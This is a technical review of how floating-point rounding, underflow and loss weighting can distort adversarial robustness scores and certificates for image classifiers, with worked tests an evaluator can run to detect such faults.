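Experiments on real networks also produce large differences that float32 rounding can't plausibly explain. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model whose logits lie unusually close to zero. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 52.34% robust accuracy, but 18.29% after they rescaled the logits so that the largest absolute value was 10. They attribute the original failure to the loss changing too little between steps, but a small change in the loss is not in itself a problem for a sign-based attack. A better explanation is that cross-entropy gave the wrong classes nearly equal weights. If two wrong classes have logits 0.5 apart, the less likely one gets 61% of the other's weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces this to 0.7%.

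Hypersphere embedding also produces logits so close together that the gradient of an unscaled attack is spread across many classes, which would explain why MIFPE gains more on it than on TRADES. If rounding were the cause, softmax errors of roughly one part in ten million would have to produce a difference of 7.6 points.

Shrinking logits of ordinary size weakens the attack instead of strengthening it. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with floating-point weights by 0.1, its robust accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 61.27%. For two classes with a logit gap of 1 and a logit gradient of 1, this scaling would raise the published float32 error bound only from 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Errors that small should flip about one gradient sign in a million, which cannot account for the 12.5-point rise in robust accuracy.

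*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a cause of attack failure that does not involve exponentials. The margin loss has one term that raises the best wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. The two terms can pull a pixel in opposite directions. If one term's gradient is much larger, it can lead the attack to a dead end that the other would have avoided. The paper's Margin Decomposition attack uses a single term for the first 20 steps and the full margin for the other 80, switching the starting term at each restart. It uses no softmax and does not rescale the logits.

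Some of their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Model | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with margin loss | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 52.74 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 45.07 |

Removing the exponentials did not usefully strengthen the attack on either model, but changing the direction of the early steps did. On TRADES, the improvement of 2.2 points is about as large as Yu and Xu's improvement with MIFPE. The change in direction may not explain all of it, because Margin Decomposition also uses much larger steps at first. But Ma and colleagues also aimed the ordinary margin loss at each wrong class in turn, using the same small steps as in their PGD attack but more of them in total, and this reduced accuracy on TRADES to 52.61%. In Yu and Xu's tests, however, the untargeted margin loss did improve on cross-entropy,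 by 1.3 points on TRADES.

Ma and colleagues also trained networks with label smoothing, which gives part of the target probability to the wrong classes. An otherwise undefended network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 10.86% under PGD and 0.00% under Margin Decomposition. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15% but slightly lowered it under Margin Decomposition, from 44.70% to 44.54%. At the smoothing strength they used, a ten-class network that fits its labels perfectly has a logit gap of a little over 2, which is too small for underflow or absorption to occur.

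Recent results on switching losses fit both rounding and divided effort. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, cross-entropy worked better at the start of an attack than at the end, as both explanations would predict. Their eight main models kept 0.8 to 6.2 points more accuracy under cross-entropy alone than under the targeted attack. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the difference was 5.3 to 6.2 points on datasets with 100 or 200 classes and 2.8 to 4.3 points on those with ten. Divided effort could explain this, since the weight is spread over more classes, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Yu and Xu's CIFAR-100 results show no clear increase in the difference.

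### When underflow is the better explanation

Direction can also get too much of the credit. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers with the logits divided by a temperature τ and attacked them without the division. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies in percent were:

| Training temperature τ | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
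|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradients that are small and point towards all the wrong classes at once. They did not test for underflow, but it would explain the results more simply. As with defensive distillation, a network trained at a high temperature learns larger logits. Accuracy jumps between τ = 10 and τ = 30. If the gap after division by τ is between about 3.5 and 10 for most images, the undivided gap is below the underflow threshold of 103 at τ = 10 and above it at τ = 30.

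They also found that the attack barely changed the logits of the high-temperature models. A zero gradient would explain this, because the attack would stay where it started, whereas an attack that followed a poor direction would normally change the logits. The attack omitted the temperature to avoid weakening the gradients, but this probably made them vanish. The models' lack of robustness to targeted attacks is also consistent with underflow, because a combined log-softmax function gives a targeted attack a full-size gradient. This diagnosis remains an inference without measured logit gaps or a count of zero gradient components.

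### What would decide the question?

The later paper by Yu and colleagues does not separate the two explanations. They argue that the consistent advantage of MIFPE and T-MIFPE over cross-entropy reveals a weakness caused by floating-point errors. But both losses change the rounding errors and also the weighting of the wrong classes, and the main text does not report repeating any attack in a second number format. Xie and colleagues independently confirmed that MIFPE is a strong attack on most of their 29 models, but this does not show why it is strong.

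A better comparison would remove the numerical problem without changing the exact direction. One loss that does this is

L = log Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) − z_y.

This is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to the wrong classes together. Its gradient is

∇L = Σ_{i≠y} q_i ∇(z_i − z_y), with q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y).

The loss L is the log-sum-exp of the wrong logits minus the true logit. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient divided by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class, so in exact arithmetic a sign-based attack takes the same steps with either loss. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(L)), so the two losses also rank all points in the same order. In the gradient of L, the weights q_i on the wrong classes add up to 1 and the weight on the true class is −1, however large the gap between the true and wrong logits. If the program subtracts the largest wrong logit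 before summing the exponentials, neither underflow nor absorption can remove the main terms.

The experiment would run cross-entropy, the log-odds loss L and MIFPE from the same starting points, with the same step sizes, in float32 and float64. The network, the loss, the backward pass and the stored image would all have to use the chosen format. For models with ordinary gaps, the two explanations predict different results:

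| Comparison | If rounding is the main cause | If direction is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy in float32 and float64 | much lower score in float64 | nearly equal scores |
| Cross-entropy and MIFPE, both in float64 | nearly equal scores | MIFPE still lower |
| Cross-entropy and log-odds, both in float32 | lower score with log-odds if the softmax is at fault | nearly equal scores |
| Scaled and unscaled loss on a two-class task | scaling helps | nearly equal scores |

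Yu and Xu have done part of this for TRADES. They ran ordinary PGD and MIFPE (their fixed-T attack at T = 1) in both formats. The results favour direction as the cause, but they present them only as curves for one model, without a table of scores or a comparison of the gradients.

Comparing gradient signs would make the test more direct. An evaluator would compute the cross-entropy gradient in float32 and float64 at a set of images, including some close to the decision boundary, and count the pixels where the signs differ. The evaluator would then count the sign differences between the cross-entropy and MIFPE gradients in float64, using the same images because two separate attacks soon reach different ones. If rounding is responsible, switching formats should flip many signs, especially among the larger gradient components. Switching formats should flip very few signs, and switching losses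 many, if the cause is instead that the two losses have different gradient directions.

The neural level sets model would test whether the experiment can detect a numerical failure. Cross-entropy should still fail there in float64, because the logit gaps are too large. The log-odds loss should restore a usable gradient even in float32. Any remaining difference between its score and MIFPE's would measure how much the weighting of the wrong classes contributes on that model.

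## Can numerical error outside the gradient change a robustness score?

Yes, but in float32 the change is usually negligible for an image classifier that nobody has manipulated. Rounding in the prediction can move an input across the decision boundary in either direction, and rounding in the perturbation budget can make an attack slightly too strong or too weak. Invalid outputs can distort a score much more, and whether they raise or lower it depends on the evaluation code. Numerical errors in certificates can overstate robustness, and an attacker who chooses the network's weights can make that overstatement very large.

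### Sums that depend on their order

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition because the computer rounds after every step. In float32, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because absorption deletes the 1, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, and some programs let each thread add its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order can then differ between runs, so the same input and weights can produce different logits.

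In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can change a classifier's answer. They began with a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and chooses a class by the sum's sign. They picked inputs whose exact weighted sum is zero, which puts them on the decision boundary. The computed sum varied by about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ over 1,000 identical runs, and by about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ when they deliberately tried 1,000 different orders. As they moved the inputs away from the boundary, the answers stopped changing between identical runs at a distance of 0.7 × 10⁻⁹, and between deliberate reorderings at 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

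These ranges are surprisingly wide for float64, the stated format for this experiment. If the inputs have a standard deviation of about 1, the usual error bound for a sum of 1,000 terms is only about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Much larger inputs, or lower precision somewhere in the calculation, would explain the difference.

An attacker can also influence the order of floating-point additions by running another process on the same GPU. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in such a process and searched for the matrix size that most often made the model give the answer they wanted. This worked at least 82.7% of the time for inputs close enough to the decision boundary.

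Their larger experiments used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They tested three architectures (GraphSAGE, GAT and GCN) on three datasets (CORA, CiteSeer and PubMed), with 100 trained models for each combination. They ran every input 10,000 times and counted it as misclassified if even one run gave the wrong class. They also used gradients to search for the order of additions that maximised the loss. This search assumes the GPU could produce any order, so it may find failures that never occur in practice.

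The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500 for a ten-layer GraphSAGE model on CORA. The "targeted" attack narrows the gap between the two most likely classes.

| Attack and size | Fixed order | 10,000 runs | Background workload | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
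| Targeted, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |

Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the order of additions can overstate robust accuracy by up to 4.6%, which they attribute to the targeted attack of size 0.01. Their counts give a smaller effect, a fall from 316 to 303 correct answers, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original score. The worst orders lowered accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points. Results for the targeted attack varied widely between trained models, with a standard deviation of 21 correct answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ordinary repetition did not change the average, even though one wrong run out of 10,000 was enough to count as a failure.

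They expect the results to extend to other architectures, but image classifiers are probably less affected. Graph networks in the library they used combine information from neighbouring nodes using operations that have no fixed order by default. Image classifiers mostly use convolutions and matrix multiplications, which usually add in the same order on a given machine with a given batch size, though changing the hardware, batch size or software can change that order. *TAO* also lists merging several operations into one as a source of variation.

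A rough estimate suggests that numerical error outside the gradient matters little in float32. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 test images survive an attack with a margin below 0.1 between the top two logits, and these margins are evenly spread. An error of 10⁻⁵ in the margin could then change the prediction for about 0.1 images. An error of 0.01, which is plausible in float16, could change about 100. Some images that the attack had broken would become correct again, so much of the change should cancel. This fits Yu and Xu's finding that ordinary PGD left almost the same robust accuracy in all three formats.

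### Rounding at the edge of the budget

An ℓ∞ attack keeps each pixel between x − ε and x + ε, but the computer rounds these limits. A rounded limit can lie outside the allowed range by up to half the distance between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, that distance is 2⁻²⁴ in float32, 2⁻¹¹ in float16 and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16. The table compares the largest possible overshoot with the common budget of 8/255.

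| Format | Largest overshoot | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% |
| float16 | 0.00024 | 0.8% |
| bfloat16 | 0.0020 | 6.2% |

An overshoot lets the attack exceed its perturbation budget, so the score understates robustness. On TRADES, accuracy falls from about 85% to 53% as the budget grows from zero to 8/255, an average of about 4 points for each 1/255. If every pixel overshot by the largest amount, the score would be too low by about 0.25 points in float16 and 2 points in bfloat16. In float32, the error would be far less than one image in 10,000.

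The actual error is smaller and can make the budget too small instead of too large. The budget 8/255 is slightly more than 1/32, but for bright pixels, both 16-bit formats round the limits to exactly 1/32 from the stored pixel. This makes the budget 0.4% too small and slightly overstates robustness. For some pixels between 0.25 and 0.5, the float16 limit is outside the budget by 0.00012.

A program can enforce the budget exactly by correcting the limits one pixel at a time. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) start one floating-point number beyond the computed limit, then step back towards the original pixel until the difference is within ε in both float32 and float64.

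Rounding can cause a much larger violation of an ℓ2 budget if the program adds the squared changes in float16. Suppose an attack changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image equally, and the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1. Each squared change is then 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the program adds the squares one after another, the total stops growing at 1/64, just as the float16 sum of ones stopped at 2,048. The computed length is therefore 1/8 instead of 1. Similarly, a perturbation of length 8 would have a computed length of 1 and pass a check for a budget of 1.

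### Saving the attack as an 8-bit image

Saving an adversarial image in an ordinary image file rounds every colour value to the nearest of 256 levels, so any change smaller than half a level disappears. An ℓ∞ attack that moves pixels by exactly eight levels is unaffected, but an ℓ2 attack can lose most of its changes because it spreads them over many pixels.

The next table shows the effect on a 224 × 224 colour image, assuming an 8-bit original and normally distributed changes. The third column gives the share of the intended increase in loss that remains, to first order.

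| ℓ2 budget | Pixel changes that disappear | Increase in loss that remains | Length after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 76% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 5% | 0.07 |

At a budget of 1, the surviving changes grow enough to make up for the lost ones, but the saved image then exceeds the budget by 9%. At a budget of 0.25, saving the image almost completely undoes the attack.

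Saving adversarial images in 8 bits before scoring them may overstate robustness if the attacker can submit arbitrary floating-point inputs. If the attacker can submit only 8-bit image files, scoring the unrounded images may understate robustness. In that case the attack should search among 8-bit images directly, because rounding the output of a finished attack can miss adversarial examples that a direct search would find.

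### Invalid outputs

NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero or infinity minus infinity. An ℓ2 attack can produce it by dividing a zero gradient by its length. A float16 network can produce it when a logit exceeds 65,504 and becomes infinite, because the softmax then subtracts infinity from itself. Once NaN enters the image, it usually spreads to every logit.

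The effect of NaN logits on the score depends on how the program tests for success. NumPy and PyTorch treat NaN as larger than any number when finding the largest logit, and if all the logits are NaN, they normally return the first class. If the program then compares that class with the true one, it will count every image from the other classes as a successful attack. With ten equally common classes, an attack that produced only NaN would appear to break 90% of the correctly classified images, which greatly understates robustness.

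Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that records an attack as successful only when a wrong logit exceeds the true one will make the opposite error and count every NaN output as robust. NaN can also pass a budget check that rejects images whose change is greater than ε, but it fails a check that accepts only changes less than or equal to ε.

### Certificates for linear classifiers

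Many certificates give a radius, the length of the largest perturbation they cover. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the largest valid radius is the distance from the input x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If the computer rounds this value up, an adversarial example can lie within the computed radius.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for such examples. Their attack moves an input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius and then tries many neighbouring floating-point perturbations. The computed length of a perturbation can also be too small, so they judged success under two threat models. In the weak model, the computed length must not exceed the computed radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must not exceed that radius, so an error in measuring the perturbation can't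 create a false success.

| Classifier | Success rate, weak model | Success rate, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |

All these rates should be zero. For the random classifiers, the weak rate levels off near 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. For the networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's computed distance from the original input. The verifier β-CROWN, which proves bounds on a network's outputs, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such cases.

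The violations are real but can be extremely small. One digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the successful perturbation had a computed length of 333.6087764918924. Errors of this size would rarely change the share of images certified at a fixed radius. But subtracting a small safety margin does not always restore the guarantee. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 billion for which rounding changed the radius by about 1,000.

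They recommend rounded interval arithmetic instead. The program replaces each number with an interval that contains the exact value, and after every operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It then reports the lower end of the interval for R. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both threat models. They left the use of interval arithmetic in network verifiers to future work.

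### Verifiers for neural networks

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that in exact arithmetic would either prove an image robust or find an adversarial example. They darkened each image until MIPVerify barely certified it, then made random changes of about 10⁻⁷ near the most vulnerable point in the perturbation budget. Across 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five convolution implementations, they found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of them. A certificate can therefore hold for one implementation of a network and fail for another.

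Verifiers with looser bounds leave some margin for rounding error. CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a network designed for the purpose.

A network designed to exploit rounding error can make the overstatement almost total. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to an MNIST classifier. The neuron outputs 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, and they used this difference to trigger a hidden change in the network's answers. The network was 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% accurate in the other. In another version, the neuron's output depended on the order of addition. When run in PyTorch on a GPU, that network was 0.11% accurate with one image per batch and 98.11% accurate with ten.

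Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration missed the change triggered by precision and the hardest of three versions triggered by order. An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in the verifier's own solver and fooled only some of the configurations. Interval arithmetic does not fully solve the problem, because it bounds the exact result and may miss a result that the deployed network produces by adding in a different order. If the order is known and fixed, a verifier can follow it and give a valid bound.

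Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11%, incorrect verdicts for 3% and no verdict for the rest.

### Randomized smoothing

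Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates p cautiously from a finite sample.

The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes that nearby inputs produce overlapping sets of noisy copies, but rounding can make those sets distinguishable. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that subtracts *a* = 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result is unchanged. Nearly all noisy copies of *a* pass this check, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around *a*, even though the prediction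 is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

Their remedy for 8-bit images rounds each noisy pixel to a fixed set of levels and draws the rounded values directly, using random integers. The corrected method certifies a radius of only 0.6 in the example. It adds almost no computing time if the evaluator reuses the same noise for every image. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of certified images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the two methods. The flaw matters mainly when somebody designs a classifier to exploit it.

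Jin and colleagues reported that up to 21.11% of smoothed certificates failed on MNIST, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. Voráček and Hein object that the attack took a majority vote without checking whether the majority was statistically reliable, and that it tried many candidates, some of which could succeed by luck. Jin and colleagues' own results support this objection. Their highest success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% when they raised the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000, a change that reduces sampling error but would not reduce rounding error.

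### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

If a Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin between two logits can change per unit of input distance, a margin greater than Lε guarantees that no perturbation within ε can close it. An underestimate of L therefore overstates robustness. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers that use Lipschitz constants. One cause is power iteration, a common method that approaches the required matrix norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these methods, one of the paper's demonstrations certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

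Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved it correct, but the proof assumes that the network itself computes without rounding. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the effect of this assumption on three ordinary float32 networks and found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among 8-bit images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

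Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this would hardly change the network, but in floating point it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced false certificates for at least 2.5% of certified images on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

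Murray's own certifier prevents this by requiring a larger margin that includes a bound on the network's rounding error. The table gives the percentage of test images that are correctly classified and certified. The results in the last column use an additional float64 run of the network to tighten the bound.

| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, float64 run added |
|---|---|---|---|
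| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The large drop on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from worst-case bounds, since the attack search found no false certificates for that network at the standard radius. Certificates that account for rounding can therefore understate robustness considerably. In float16, Murray's method certifies no images.

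## How can an evaluator tell whether a score is numerically distorted?

An evaluator can detect most numerical faults by examining one gradient per image, then measure their effect by repeating the attack with a numerically safer loss. The tests below are in rough order of increasing compute. Recomputing the gradient in float64 can miss a fault if the program uses the ordinary cross-entropy formula.

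This example shows how the tests work together. Its scores are invented, but its softmax weights are the ones float32 arithmetic would give. Suppose a ten-class float32 classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. After 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD with cross-entropy, it still classifies 620 correctly, a robust accuracy of 62%. The logit gaps are all close to 40.

### Inspecting one gradient

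The evaluator first computes the input gradient for each correctly classified image and counts the components that are exactly zero, NaN or infinite. If the whole gradient is zero, the image's survival under attack is not evidence of robustness. A nonzero gradient can still point in the wrong direction. In the invented case, the largest weight on a wrong class is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is well within float32's range, so the evaluator finds almost no zeros.

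Repeating the count during the attack helps. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, starts with a PGD run that leaves robust accuracy at 100%. It then checks the gradient's size to distinguish a zero gradient from a step that is too small.

Next, the evaluator plots the logit gaps against the thresholds for the format in use. In float32, these are 16.6 for absorption and 103 for underflow. The share of images above each threshold is more useful than the average gap, because a few huge gaps can dominate the average. In mixed precision, the narrowest format the gradient passes through sets the underflow threshold. The plot shows which faults are possible, but not whether they changed the score. Here the gaps lie between the two float32 thresholds, which suggests absorption.

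A third check can confirm it. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy weights on the logits add up to zero, so the evaluator can compute

R = |Σ w_i| / max |w_i|,

where w_i is the computed derivative of the loss with respect to logit i. R should be close to zero. In the invented case, the true class's weight is 0 instead of about −4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so nothing cancels the positive weights and R is at least 1. This check needs no backward pass through the network. It can't detect errors that arise in the network's layers, and it is undefined if every weight has underflowed.

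### AutoAttack's zero-gradient warning

AutoAttack checks for zero gradients, but not when the loss is cross-entropy. In *apgd eval*, a third-party copy of the Auto-PGD code, the check runs only for the DLR losses and only at the starting point of each run. A user who runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone gets no warning from this check, even if every gradient is zero.

The standard ensemble runs cross-entropy first, then runs targeted DLR on the images that are still classified correctly. DLR avoids underflow in the softmax, so the final score can be reasonable even if the cross-entropy attack had no effect. A warning under DLR more likely means that the gradient vanished inside the network.

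The warning can also be a false alarm. If the true class has the third-largest logit, the untargeted DLR loss equals 1 regardless of the logits' values, so its gradient is zero. But the classifier already misclassifies that image, so the attack has succeeded.

AutoAttack also warns about classifiers with random outputs, which can make an evaluation unreliable for other reasons. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes that warning as easy to miss.

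### Comparing gradients in float64

In float64, absorption begins at a gap of 36.7, so at a gap of 40 an ordinary float64 cross-entropy function loses the true class's term just as float32 does. The float32 and float64 gradients would agree at nearly every pixel even though both would be wrong. A full float64 attack might still do better, because it would recover the missing term once the gap fell below 36.7, while a float32 attack would recover it only below 16.6.

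A reliable comparison uses the log-odds loss from the earlier discussion of rounding, which keeps the true class's term at any gap. The evaluator can use it in two stages:

1. Recompute the last layer and the loss weights in float64, then send those weights back through the rest of the network in float32. If many signs differ from the original cross-entropy gradient, the fault is in the loss or the last layer.
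2. Recompute the whole gradient in float64, including the forward pass. Any further changes come from rounding in the other layers.

In the hypothetical example, the first stage should change about a quarter of the signs, based on the earlier estimate for a single dominant wrong class and independent logit gradients. The second stage should change very few.

Counting signs treats large and small components alike. A better measure of the damage is

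Σ g_k s_k / Σ |g_k|,

where g_k is the float64 gradient at pixel k and s_k is the sign that the original program computed. This is the share of the best first-order increase in the log-odds loss that an ℓ∞ step keeps. By the same estimate it is about 71%. The comparison describes one point in the attack, so the evaluator should repeat it at later steps, including some near the decision boundary.

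The attack code can undo a change of precision. The Auto-PGD code in *apgd eval* converts every image to float32. If a user wraps a float64 network so that it accepts those images, the program converts the final gradient back to float32. This conversion is harmless at a logit gap of 40, but at 150 it would make a cross-entropy gradient zero again.

### Repeating the attack

The evaluator can now measure how much the fault changed the score. The simplest way is to divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack each time, as Croce and Hein did with the neural level sets model. The divisor at which the score falls suggests the cause. Dividing by 10 shrinks a logit gap of 40 to 4, which removes absorption. The three divisors shrink a gap of 5,000 to 500, where float32 still underflows, to 50, where absorption remains, and to 5, where neither occurs.

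Division also changes the attack's direction in exact arithmetic, so a lower score doesn't prove that numerical error distorted the original one, and an unchanged or higher score doesn't rule that out.

The log-odds loss separates the numerical effect from the change of direction, because a consistent difference between its ℓ∞ PGD score and that of cross-entropy must come from numerical error. A scale-invariant loss such as DLR, or the Carlini–Wagner margin, then shows whether a different direction helps further. The evaluator should use the same starting points and step sizes throughout. For the invented classifier, the results might be:

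| Loss | Images still correct, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 620 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 10 | 461 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 100 | 470 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 1,000 | 474 |
| Log-odds | 466 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 458 |

Attacking with the log-odds loss removes 154 images from the robust count, and numerical error accounts for that part of the overestimate. The Carlini–Wagner loss removes another eight because it leads the attack in a different direction. The evaluator should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, so the final score is at most 45.8%.

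If a margin loss also has a zero gradient, the problem is probably inside the network, and rescaling the logits won't help. In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) examined a defence that saturates a network's activations, which brings their derivatives close to zero. They found that attacks failed because of numerical limits in the gradient calculation, and stabilising the gradients made the attacks succeed.

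### Attacks that use no gradients

A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack normally needs many more evaluations of the network than a working gradient attack and finds fewer adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a gradient-free attack that outperforms a gradient attack as strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide failures.

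If Square Attack leaves 580 images correctly classified in the invented case, it must have broken at least 40 images that cross-entropy PGD missed, so the original 62% is too high. Lee and Chandrakasan saw the same warning sign, a black-box attack that was stronger than a white-box one, in an undefended CIFAR-10 network with near-zero losses.

This test can't identify the cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that gradient attacks failed on fully differentiable classifiers even though the researchers had checked for numerical anomalies. It also warns that gradient-free attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles, so a failed gradient-free attack doesn't prove robustness.

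Lee and Chandrakasan found two further causes that higher precision would not fix:

- **Units that switch on or off during a step.** A single FGSM step with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in a small network and changed the winning input in 20.60% of its max-pooling units. The gradient at the starting point didn't describe the network after the step. On one SVHN network, using smooth substitutes in the backward pass lowered the FGSM score from 49.74% to 39.69%.
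- **Too few steps.** A network trained with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without regularisation. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1%.

### Rechecking the saved images

The evaluator should also save the adversarial images in the format that the attacker could submit, reload them and measure in float64 how far each one is from its original. This catches images that exceed the perturbation budget. The evaluator should then classify the saved images with another batch size, on other hardware and in other number formats. The final images from failed attacks are worth including, because some may lie just short of the decision boundary.

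A few changed predictions in both directions suggest ordinary rounding near the boundary. If many successful attacks stop working, the likely cause is the saved format or a difference in preprocessing. The test can't reveal adversarial examples that the attack never reached, so the invented classifier could pass and still have its score of 62%.

Mistakes in the nominal budget can change a score more than float32 rounding does. RobustBench lists some CIFAR-10 models, including TRADES, with a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. At roughly four points of accuracy per 1/255, this difference changes the score by about 0.4 points.

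No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how bfloat16 arithmetic affects gradient-based attacks on large language models.

### Guidelines and benchmark practice

Several general tests in the checklist by Carlini and colleagues can expose numerical faults. The checklist mentions that saturated activations can make gradients vanish, but it has no item on floating-point precision. One of its tests runs an attack with no limit on the perturbation, which should eventually fool the classifier on every image. An attack with a zero gradient fails this test if it starts from the original image, because it never moves. With a random start, the noise alone might fool the classifier and hide the fault.

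Another recommended test for whether an attack has converged is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. This can give false reassurance when the gradient is zero, because extra steps change nothing and the attack appears to have converged. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six quantitative indicators that automatically detect failures in an attack's optimisation, so that evaluators don't have to apply such checks by hand.

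*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) deals with doubtful evaluations partly by excluding classifiers that use randomness, run an optimisation loop when classifying, or have input gradients that are generally zero. The zero-gradient rule is aimed at designs such as quantised inputs. It doesn't exclude every model whose cross-entropy gradient underflows. The neural level sets model, for example, is on the leaderboard.

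When AutoAttack flags a potentially unreliable result, the organisers run additional attacks adapted to the model and invite others to do the same. The leaderboard shows the lowest known score beside AutoAttack's. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list included these corrections:

| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known score | Source of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | adversarial examples transferred from the model it was based on |
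| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with an approximate backward pass |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

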